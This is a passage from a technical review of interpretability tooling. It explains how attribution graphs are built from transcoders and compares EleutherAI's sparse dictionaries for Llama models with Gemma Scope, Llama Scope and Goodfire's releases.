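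Calibration removes most false positives, but it also sets many correct predictions to zero. The cutoff also depended on only a handful of predictions, because an average latent is active on about 10 of 10,000 tokens. When Paulo and Belrose calibrated to the true activations on the test passages, the rewritten model did better than the zero baseline. That version uses information a predictor wouldn't normally have, but they expected calibrating on 100,000 passages to bring a similar gain. They lacked the resources to test this. They also suggested showing the explainer pairs of very similar latents, so that it describes how they differ.

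### From a prompt to an attribution graph

Circuit tracing keeps the transcoder's encoder and uses explanations only as labels. Its product is an attribution graph, which shows how tokens and latents combined to produce one prediction. Anthropic developed the method, and Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open implementation. It works as follows:

1. The software runs the model on a prompt and records which transcoder latents are active at each layer and token position.
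2. At each layer and position, it subtracts the transcoder's output from the real MLP's output. The difference becomes an error node. With the errors added back, the transcoders reproduce the model's computation on this prompt exactly.
3. It freezes the attention patterns and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at their values for this prompt. The score of each latent, before its activation function, is then a linear function of the token embeddings, earlier latents and error nodes.
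4. It picks the outputs to explain, by default the ten likeliest next tokens, or fewer if those already cover 95% of the probability.
5. It works backwards from each output and each active latent to find the direct effect of everything before it.
6. It prunes the graph to the nodes and connections with the most influence. A researcher then groups related latents into supernodes and names them.

The direct effect of latent *s* on the score of a later latent *t* is the product from the previous section with a matrix $J$ added:

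$$A_{s \to t} = z_s \; e_t^{\top} J\, d_s$$

Here $z$ is a latent's value, $d$ its decoder vector and $e$ its encoder vector. The matrix $J$ maps a vector from where *s* writes to where *t* reads in the frozen model, including through attention to later positions. Apart from fixed bias terms, the contributions in the graph add up to the latent's score. For example, a score of 6 could be the sum of 3 from one earlier latent, 0.8 from another, 1.5 from a token embedding and 0.7 from an error node.

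A skip term doesn't add a node. Because it is linear, it becomes part of $J$. If one MLP lies between *s* and *t* at the same position, and attention is left out, the path is

$$J = N_t\,(I + W_{\text{skip}}\,N)$$

where $N$ and $N_t$ are the frozen normalisations before the middle MLP and before *t*. The identity is the path along the residual stream, and the second term is the path through the skip matrix. If the first contributes 2 to a latent's score and the second 0.5, the graph shows a single connection of 2.5. A latent can thus affect later layers through MLPs whose own latents play no part in the connection.

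An error node holds what the dictionary missed, such as the −1 in the toy case from the first section. It can affect later latents, but it has no description and the graph doesn't trace where it came from. Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attended to one token rather than another, only that information moved between them.

### A graph for Llama 3.2 1B

In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Decode Research and the interpretability company Goodfire AI published a joint review, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. In it, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues summarise a graph that Michael Hanna and Aaron Mueller studied in Llama 3.2 1B. The prompt is "Because the suspect changed the file". "The file" may be what the suspect changed, in which case the sentence could continue "he was arrested", or it may be the subject of the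 next clause, which could continue "was discarded". The next token therefore indicates which reading the model is following.

The graph contained latents for tokens that end a clause and for tokens that are the subject of a sentence, which suggested that the model tracks clause boundaries and uses them to choose a reading. When the researchers tested this by changing the values of these latents, the model continued the fragment differently, so the latents affect how it resolves the ambiguity. The review gives no probabilities to show how large the effect was.

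Hanna and colleagues give numbers for another model, Gemma 2 2B, with the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph had a group of latents for Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, which suggests that the model first identifies the state. They multiplied the Texas latents by −4 and set the latents for California, found with a prompt about Oakland, to ten times their original value.

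| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Not in the top five | 30.3% |

The model's answer changed to the capital of the state the researchers had inserted, as the graph predicts. But the researchers changed these latents much more than the latents normally vary, so the test shows what the latents can do more clearly than how much they usually matter. Lindsey and colleagues also found direct paths from Dallas to Austin in Gemma 2 2B, so the model doesn't depend only on the intermediate step.

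### EleutherAI's code and the "mntss" weights

EleutherAI wrote an attribution library, *Attribute*, at about the same time as circuit-tracer was developed. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built circuit-tracer as members of Anthropic's fellowship programme, with mentors from the company, according to Anthropic's *open source circuit tracing*. They say EleutherAI's code implements the same algorithm. By June 2025, EleutherAI had uploaded a graph for Gelu-4L, a small four-layer model, to Neuronpedia (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*).

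circuit-tracer became the more visible of the two because Neuronpedia built it into its website, where users could make graphs without installing anything. They had generated more than 7,000 by the time of the August review.

EleutherAI also published *clt-training*, a library for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). An ordinary, or per-layer, transcoder (PLT) predicts the output of one MLP. A latent in a CLT reads from one layer but has a separate decoder vector for that layer's MLP and every later one. If a feature builds up over several layers, a CLT can represent it with one latent, which makes the graph smaller. But a CLT with 32,768 latents at each of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers has 16 encoders and 136 decoder matrices, or about 10 billion weights, several times as many as the model itself.

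Like sparsify, clt-training computes activations during training, so it can't shuffle tokens from different texts. Lindsey and colleagues found that training without shuffling was less stable but had little effect on the final result.

The library also uses an unusual split of the work between GPUs, in which they exchange only the active latents and each computes part of the output vector. In a test on four GPUs with 524,288 latents, this used 47.8% of the theoretical computing capacity, compared with 40% for a split by latents. GroupMax, the experimental alternative to TopK in sparsify, raised the share used to 65.3%.

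The origin of the Llama 3.2 1B transcoders on EleutherAI's account is less certain. The label "mntss" is the Hugging Face account where Hanna and colleagues published their transcoders. They trained both the PLTs and the CLTs for Llama 3.2 1B with ReLU, but don't name the training library. The PyPI page for *circuit-tracer* lists them as `mntss/transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B` and `mntss/clt-llama-3.2-1b-524k`, and the library loads them directly.

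EleutherAI's skip set appears from its name to have the same origin, but neither its file listing nor the page for the version without a skip term confirms this. The set covers the MLPs at all 16 layers, as circuit tracing requires. A user named nev uploaded it and also saved a set of its latent activations in *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-skip-transcoder-cache*.

EleutherAI also has a related set for GPT-2, *gpt2-mntss-transcoder-relu-sp6-skip*, in which the file for one layer is 404 megabytes. This fits a skip transcoder with 131,072 latents at two bytes per weight, the same number of latents as the GPT-2 transcoders in the August review. The "mntss" sets may therefore be models from that joint project. The folders follow sparsify's layout, with a `cfg.json` and a file called `sae.safetensors`, but this doesn't show which library trained the weights, because someone could have converted them from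 another format.

The releases include no CLT weights from EleutherAI. In *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, Lin (2025) announced open CLTs alongside the review. They were for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, the two models for which Hanna and colleagues had trained CLTs.

### Which transcoders make better graphs

Four teams compared eleven types of transcoder for the August review. Most of the tests used GPT-2 small, with 100 million training tokens and 260 prompts. The teams used 131,072 latents per layer for PLTs and 32,768 for CLTs so that the types had roughly equal numbers of weights.

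Their main measure was the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than to error nodes. A score of 0.72 means that 28% of the influence starts in errors. The review presents the comparison mainly as charts, with these results:

| Type | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | Generally the best | Better than PLTs |
| PLT | Worse than CLTs, but not dramatically | Worse than CLTs |
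| Skip PLT | Lower reconstruction error than a PLT, but usually a lower replacement score | Some advantage over PLTs, but less than CLTs |
| Incremental CLT, which shares decoders between layers | About the same as a PLT | — |
| Incremental CLT with a skip term | About the same as a CLT | — |

At least for circuit tracing, the result for skip transcoders weakens EleutherAI's January 2025 case for them, which rested partly on better reconstruction. The linear term improves reconstruction whatever its input contains, including errors from earlier layers, but the replacement score counts only the part that comes from readable nodes. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that skip terms carry earlier errors forward and amplify them. They don't regard skip PLTs as a clear improvement on ordinary ones, despite the more favourable result on Llama.

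Better predictions don't guarantee a better graph either. The teams fine-tuned a GPT-2 skip PLT so that the model with every MLP replaced would match the original model's predictions more closely. The KL divergence from the original model fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and unexplained variance hardly changed, going from 0.226 to 0.23. But the replacement score got worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

The activation function mattered less. TopK, ReLU and JumpReLU performed similarly on Llama, which supports EleutherAI's choice of TopK, the one that needs the least tuning. The review also advises against making transcoders as sparse as the final graph. The best results came from training with about 5 to 10 times as many active latents as the researcher wanted to keep, then pruning the rest.

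### Whether the replacement computes like the model

An attribution graph describes a model whose MLPs have been replaced by transcoders. Error nodes make this model's activations and output match the original's on one prompt, but the transcoders might reach that output by different steps than the original model does.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on LessWrong, shows that this can happen in a small two-layer network with hand-set weights and four inputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each +1 or −1. The first layer computes whether *a* differs from *b* and whether *c* differs from *d*, and the second computes whether both are true. A CLT trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly, but no second-layer latent was ever active. Eight first-layer latents had become a lookup table that wrote the final answer directly, so a graph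 from this CLT would show one step instead of the network's two.

The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut, because activating another latent in the second layer adds to the penalty, while giving an already active latent an extra decoder vector adds little or nothing. A high replacement score doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the score counts reconstruction errors, and the shortcut can occur even when reconstruction is perfect.

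The team also looked for signs of the problem in real models. In a CLT for GPT-2 small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers, while jointly trained PLTs had similar numbers across layers. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B made with Hanna and colleagues' CLT, nearly all the influence on the top prediction came from latents in the first two layers, whereas with Google's PLTs the influence was spread fairly evenly. The team acknowledges that this evidence is indirect. When a feature builds up over several layers, a CLT should represent it with a latent in the earliest of them, so some shift towards early layers is expected even when the graph is right.

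PLTs avoid this shortcut because a latent can contribute only to its own layer's MLP. A skip term connects layers, but only through a fixed linear map, so it can't store a lookup table. PLTs can still be wrong in other ways. As described in the previous section, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a PLT's response to small input changes poorly matched the MLP's.

Comparisons with circuits found by other methods give mixed results. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* traces how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The CLT produced interpretable latents that helped with the task, including one active only for years ending in numbers near 11. Goodfire treats this as support for the method but notes differences from the circuit found earlier. One latent promoted even numbers after odd ones, which is unrelated to the task.

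Addition shows the disagreement more clearly. Other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs instead show latents for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a table. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures. Training rewards transcoders for preserving information but not its arrangement.

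The best evidence in favour comes from interventions, because they test the original model. In addition to the Dallas example, Hanna and colleagues suppressed the latents for Spanish while Gemma 2 2B continued a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and the model switched to English. A graph with the wrong intermediate steps would often fail such tests. In the two-step network above, for example, disabling the second-layer neuron destroys the answer, although the CLT's graph gives that layer no role. Researchers should treat a graph as a hypothesis and intervene on its intermediate steps, not only on its inputs or final outputs. Many graphs are never tested this way, because so much of the influence comes from error nodes that researchers can't follow the important paths.

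### Work in 2026

Research in 2026 has mostly built on circuit-tracer and newer transcoders rather than on EleutherAI's weights. Draye, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, another library for training CLTs, which uses circuit-tracer to compute its graphs. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) presents a pipeline that automatically groups and names latents. The pipeline found a supernode for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals. It also annotated 200 graphs for Wikipedia text and used a language model to select those worth a closer look.

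To address the gap left by frozen attention, the research group OpenMOSS added interpretable units for attention alongside the transcoders. Neuronpedia now generates graphs that include both for Qwen3 1.7B.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's comparison of 13 public transcoders is the clearest use in 2026 of skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B, but it examines the transcoders themselves and doesn't trace circuits with them. No study from 2026 appears to have published attribution graphs based on EleutherAI's copies of the "mntss" sets. Researchers who want to trace circuits in Llama 3.2 1B have little reason to choose those copies, since circuit-tracer already supports the better-documented PLTs and CLTs from Hanna and colleagues. EleutherAI's own skip transcoder from January 2025 has some users, with 40 downloads in one month on Hugging Face, but the download count doesn't show how they used it.

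## How the design choices differ from other laboratories' releases

EleutherAI's dictionaries for the 8B Llama models came out at about the same time as several larger or more polished releases. In August 2024, Google DeepMind released more than 400 dictionaries for its Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024, *Gemma Scope*). A group at Fudan University followed in October 2024 with 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B (He, Shu et al., 2024, *Llama Scope*). Goodfire released one dictionary for each of two Llama models in January 2025 (Goodfire, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). Google released its second suite, for Gemma 3, in December 2025 (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*).

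The table compares these releases with EleutherAI's. A dash marks an unconfirmed detail.

| | EleutherAI, 8B Llama sets | Gemma Scope | Llama Scope | Goodfire | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B and 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, parts of 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | Gemma 3 from 270M to 27B, base and chat versions |
| Activation function | TopK | JumpReLU | TopK, converted to JumpReLU | Probably ReLU | JumpReLU |
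| Places | Residual stream; MLP outputs at two layers | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs at every layer of 2B and 9B; transcoders for 2B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, and transcoders at all 32 layers | Layer 19 of the 8B model, layer 50 of the 70B model | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, and transcoders at every layer; some multi-layer dictionaries |
| Latents | 131,072 or 262,144 | 16,384 to about 1 million | 32,768 and 131,072 | About 65,536 for the 70B model | 16,384 to about 1 million |
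| Sparsity levels | One per dictionary, adjustable in the 64x set | Several per place | One, about 50 active latents | One, with 91 (8B) or 121 (70B) active latents | Two at every layer, three at four chosen layers |
| Training text | RedPajama | Text like Gemma 1's training data | SlimPajama | Chat logs | Text like Gemma 3's training data, then chats |
| Tokens | 8.5 billion for the finished dictionaries | 4 to 16 billion | — | — | — |
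| Random seeds | Not recorded in the configuration files | The same for every dictionary | — | — | Extra seeds at four layers |
| Evaluation published with the weights | None | Fit, effect on predictions, interpretability | Fit, effect on predictions, interpretability | Number of active latents | Fit, effect on predictions, interpretability |
| Licence | MIT | CC-BY-4.0 | — | Llama 3.3 licence for the 70B model | CC-BY-4.0 |
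| Training code | Open library | Tutorial notebook | Open library | — | Tutorial notebook |

OpenAI's earlier set of sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small is the closest to EleutherAI's in design, because EleutherAI adopted OpenAI's TopK recipe. OpenAI also published its training code. The main difference for users is the model, since GPT-2 small runs on almost any computer but lacks many of the abilities that can be studied in Llama 3.

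### TopK and JumpReLU

Google's dictionaries use JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own learned threshold $\theta_i$:

$$z_i = \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if } s_i > \theta_i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $s_i$ is the latent's score. In the toy dictionary from the first section, suppose every threshold is 4.1. JumpReLU keeps the three latents with scores of 6, 5 and 4.2, while TopK with *k* = 2 keeps only the top two. If every score fell by half, TopK would still keep two latents and JumpReLU would keep none. So a JumpReLU dictionary can use more latents on some tokens than on others.

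JumpReLU's thresholds also make each latent's value depend only on its own score. In a TopK dictionary, strengthening one latent can push another below the cutoff, which complicates the editing experiments described earlier.

The drawback is a more complicated training process. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes nothing about which latents are active, so ordinary training gets no signal for adjusting it. Google's team approximates the missing gradient, which adds another setting to tune. For the first Gemma Scope, the team also had to control sparsity indirectly, by charging a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. Gemma Scope 2 replaces this with a penalty around a target number of active latents, $L^*$:

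$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^*}\,\big(\lVert z \rVert_0 - L^*\big)^2$$

where $\lVert z \rVert_0$ is the number of active latents. With a target of 50, having 100 active latents costs 100$\lambda$, the same as under the old penalty, while having exactly 50 costs nothing. TopK users get this control simply by choosing *k*.

Llama Scope combines the two approaches by training with TopK and then choosing a threshold that leaves *k* latents active on average. Users could try the same conversion on EleutherAI's dictionaries, using a sample of text to set the threshold, as long as they then remeasured the reconstruction error.

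The activation function seems to matter little for how easy latents are to understand. Lieberum and colleagues found little difference between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, using both human raters and an automated test. Llama Scope reports no significant difference between TopK and ReLU in GPT-4o's ratings of 768 latents. JumpReLU's effect on stability is less clear, because EleutherAI's seed study compared TopK only with ReLU and Gated dictionaries.

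### Coverage, widths and sparsity levels

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope cover attention outputs as well as MLP outputs and the residual stream, so researchers can examine what a layer's attention block adds, what its MLP adds, and what the stream contains afterwards. EleutherAI's 8B sets have no dictionaries for attention, so researchers can't use them to examine all three.

Releasing dictionaries of more than one width lets users check whether a finding depends on dictionary size. In Llama Scope's larger dictionary for layer 15, He and colleagues found a latent that was active only on Brexit. The most similar latent in the smaller dictionary responded to historical movements in general. Someone who had only the smaller dictionary might conclude that the model has no separate representation of Brexit. To help researchers study this effect, Gemma Scope includes dictionaries of six widths at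 one middle layer of each of its two main models.

Google could offer so many versions partly because it saved the activations and could reuse them for each additional width or sparsity level. For Gemma 2 9B, the activations for 8 billion tokens at a single place in the model took up about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes. Lieberum and colleagues estimate that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once.

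They also say that computing activations during training makes sense when disk space is limited, the disks can't be read fast enough, or the researcher already knows which settings to use. EleutherAI's library suits all three situations. But each new setting needs another full run, which may be why most of EleutherAI's dictionaries come in a single version.

### Pretraining text and chat logs

EleutherAI and the Fudan group trained on public text, so other researchers can repeat the training. Google used text from the same distribution as Gemma's training data. That text is probably closer to what the models learned from, but nobody outside Google can reproduce it.

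A dictionary also works less well on kinds of text that were scarce in its training data. When Lieberum and colleagues tested Gemma Scope on different parts of the Pile, the dictionaries harmed predictions most on Europarl, a multilingual collection. They suspect this is because the dictionaries were trained mostly on English text. EleutherAI labels its Llama dictionaries as English too, so it is worth checking how well they fit another language before using them to study it.

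Goodfire instead trained on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with chatbots. This should help the dictionary learn latents for the situations in which people use Llama, but the conversations also contain a lot of harmful material. Before the release, Goodfire removed about 30% of the 8B dictionary's latents and 3.5% of the 70B dictionary's, including dead ones. Most of the harmful latents concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. Some of the most useful latents for studying how a model recognises dangerous requests may therefore be missing.

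For Gemma Scope 2, Google took user prompts from the same collection and one other, but had the Gemma models write the replies. It fine-tuned every base-model dictionary on these conversations instead of training new dictionaries, so users can compare the base and chat versions of a dictionary latent by latent.

Dictionaries used on a chat model may not need to be trained on that model. When Lieberum and colleagues applied base-model dictionaries to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the model's loss rose only slightly more than with dictionaries trained on the chat version, though the reconstruction error looked somewhat worse. They suggest that the base dictionaries missed some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. Zhengfu He and colleagues found a similar result for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 4,000 conversations, with clear problems only at the last layer.

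These results suggest that EleutherAI's Llama dictionaries would also work reasonably well on the chat versions of the models, though EleutherAI has published no test of this. Dictionaries trained on the base models might still miss chat-specific features, such as those for refusals or politeness.

### Random seeds and comparisons between layers

Paulo and Belrose reported that all Gemma Scope dictionaries share one random seed, so latent 500 at layer 20, for example, may have started with the same vectors as latent 500 at layer 21. The residual stream changes only gradually between neighbouring layers, so training could leave the two latents similar even if a different seed would have produced a different pair. A close match between layers is then weaker evidence that the model itself carries a feature forward.

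Lieberum and colleagues recommend Gemma Scope for open problems such as matching latents across neighbouring layers. Gemma Scope 2 is better suited to this problem because it includes extra seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at four layers of each model. A researcher can measure how many latents two seeds share at the same layer and use that share as a baseline for matches between layers. In 2026, Li found no public release with two seeds, but McDougall and colleagues list the extra seeds in their overview of Gemma Scope 2.

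EleutherAI's configuration files record the number of latents and *k* but not the random seed, so users can't tell from them whether dictionaries for different layers had the same initial weights.

### Evaluation and documentation

The papers for both Google suites and Llama Scope report how well the dictionaries reconstruct activations and how much they harm the model's predictions. For example, Llama Scope's larger residual-stream dictionary for layer 15 raised the base model's cross-entropy by 0.162, which lowers the typical probability of the correct next token by about 15%. No comparable figure is available for EleutherAI's 8B dictionaries.

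He et al. calculate explained variance by dividing the squared error by $\lVert x \rVert^2$ instead of by the squared distance from the mean activation, so always guessing the mean can score well above zero. Their charts for layers 7, 15 and 23 show values between about 0.64 and 0.76, which aren't directly comparable with Li's higher figures for Pythia.

The two groups also got different results on where replacing the model's activations harms predictions least. In Gemma Scope, residual-stream dictionaries consistently did more harm than those for attention or MLP outputs. Lieberum and colleagues explain that all later layers depend on the residual stream, while one block's output is only a small part of it. Llama Scope reports that its residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than the others on all its measures, including the effect on predictions. This is surprising, because the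 Gemma Scope explanation is convincing. Users can't assume that either pattern holds for EleutherAI's dictionaries.

Google tested Gemma Scope by running both the dictionaries and the language model with 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and found a negligible effect on the results. The lower precision of EleutherAI's first Llama 3 set is therefore probably not a reason to avoid it.

Goodfire published less. It says it evaluated sparsity, reconstruction and steering, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring how well the steered model showed traits such as talking like a pirate, but its announcement gives only the average number of active latents. The dictionary size for the 70B model can be worked out from the file for Goodfire's *Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct-SAE-l50*, which contains 4.3 gigabytes of 32-bit numbers. That fits 65,536 latents for a model with 8,192 dimensions. Goodfire started from a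 recipe that Anthropic published in April 2024, which used a ReLU activation function with an L1 penalty.

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends dictionaries with 262,000 latents and 30 to 60 active ones to most people who are looking for particular features. For circuit tracing, it suggests that transcoders with 16,000 latents may be preferable because larger ones need so much computation. EleutherAI's model cards have no comparable guidance, but most of the Llama cards include a command that users can run unchanged to load a dictionary. The SAELens example on Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page has placeholders for names that users must fill in.

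### A library or a finished suite

EleutherAI's MIT licence and Google's CC-BY-4.0 licence both allow commercial use and modification, but Google's also requires users to give credit. These licences cover only the dictionaries, so users have to accept the terms for Gemma 2 or Llama separately.

In practice, the releases differ more in whether outsiders can make more dictionaries. EleutherAI and the Fudan group published their training libraries. Google DeepMind offers a notebook that teaches JumpReLU training, but it is not the system that produced Gemma Scope. Few groups could repeat that project anyway, because it used more than 20% of the compute needed to train GPT-3.

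A finished suite is clearly better for someone who wants to study Gemma or Llama 3.1 without training anything, because its dictionaries have known quality, cover every layer and come in several versions. EleutherAI's library is more useful for a model that no suite covers, as in the Qwen3 study described earlier. EleutherAI also put its first Llama 3 dictionaries online about three and a half months before the Llama Scope paper, and even unfinished weights are good enough for writing and testing analysis code.

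A library also reduces dependence on other groups' priorities. The DeepMind team says it has deprioritized fundamental SAE research. Goodfire announced in a February 2026 note in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that it had deprecated its demo and API. Its example notebooks use the API, so they may no longer run. The weights don't depend on the API, and in June 2026 Goodfire still listed both Llama dictionaries on Hugging Face. The newest of the six models on that list dated from August 2025.

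### Skip transcoders in Gemma Scope 2

Gemma Scope 2 has skip transcoders for every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models, far more than EleutherAI released. These transcoders use the same formula as EleutherAI's, except that JumpReLU replaces TopK. Google also published a version of each transcoder without the skip term, so users can measure what the term contributes.

McDougall and colleagues at Google don't credit EleutherAI for the skip term in their transcoders. They say they follow Dunefsky and colleagues, whose 2024 transcoders had no skip term, and they don't cite the January 2025 paper in which Paulo and colleagues proposed it. It isn't clear whether the Google team knew of that paper or arrived at the design independently.

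The announcement calls skip terms "strictly beneficial" and recommends them for circuit tracing. This is more positive than the joint review of August 2025, in which skip transcoders for GPT-2 reconstructed better but usually had lower replacement scores. McDougall and colleagues used a different measure, the number of latents a graph needs to account for a given share of the influence, and show the result for one prompt on Gemma 3 1B.

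Their measure may favour skip terms because a skip term adds no node to the graph, so influence can pass through it without adding to the count. A shorter list of latents could mean that the explanation is clearer, or that more of the computation has moved into the unlabelled matrix. The finding that skip terms improve reconstruction is more credible, since both EleutherAI and Google found it.

### A dictionary for layer 10 of an 8B Llama model

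Suppose a researcher wants to study the residual stream after layer 10 of an 8B Llama model. The choice depends mostly on which version of Llama they need:

| Release | What it offers for layer 10 |
|---|---|
| EleutherAI, first Llama 3 set | One dictionary for Llama 3 8B, with 131,072 latents and no published evaluation |
| EleutherAI, version 2 | None; the nearest are unfinished dictionaries for layers 9 and 11 |
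| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 sets | None; only layers 23 and 29 |
| Llama Scope | Two dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 and 131,072 latents, plus six for other places in the layer |
| Goodfire | None; only layer 19 of the 8B model |
| OpenAI, Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | None for any Llama model |

Llama Scope is the obvious choice for Llama 3.1, and its tests suggest that the dictionaries also work on the Instruct version. For the original Llama 3, EleutherAI's first set is the only one of these releases that fits. A researcher who can work with any open model of about this size could use Gemma 2 9B, which has dictionaries at two widths, with several sparsity levels for each.

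Using Llama Scope on Llama 3, or EleutherAI's set on Llama 3.1, assumes that both models represent the same features in the same directions and at a similar strength. The tests on Instruct models don't establish this, because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and most directions are likely to survive. Models trained separately can arrange the same information in different directions. Lan and colleagues' results for Pythia show how that could happen, because they found similar arrangements only after allowing for a linear transformation, which a dictionary can't apply by itself.

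A researcher can test the assumption by running both models on the same text and comparing the variance explained and the cross-entropy increase. With Llama Scope, a rise in the number of active latents can also indicate a poor fit. When He and colleagues tested their layer 15 dictionaries on texts much longer than those used in training, the reconstruction error rose by 12% and the average number of active latents rose from 50 to 55. An EleutherAI dictionary always activates *k* latents, so a poor fit does not change the count.

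If the fit is poor, the researcher could use sparsify to fine-tune the dictionary on activations from the other model. Google fine-tuned its Gemma 3 dictionaries for the chat models and found that training converged faster than from a random start.
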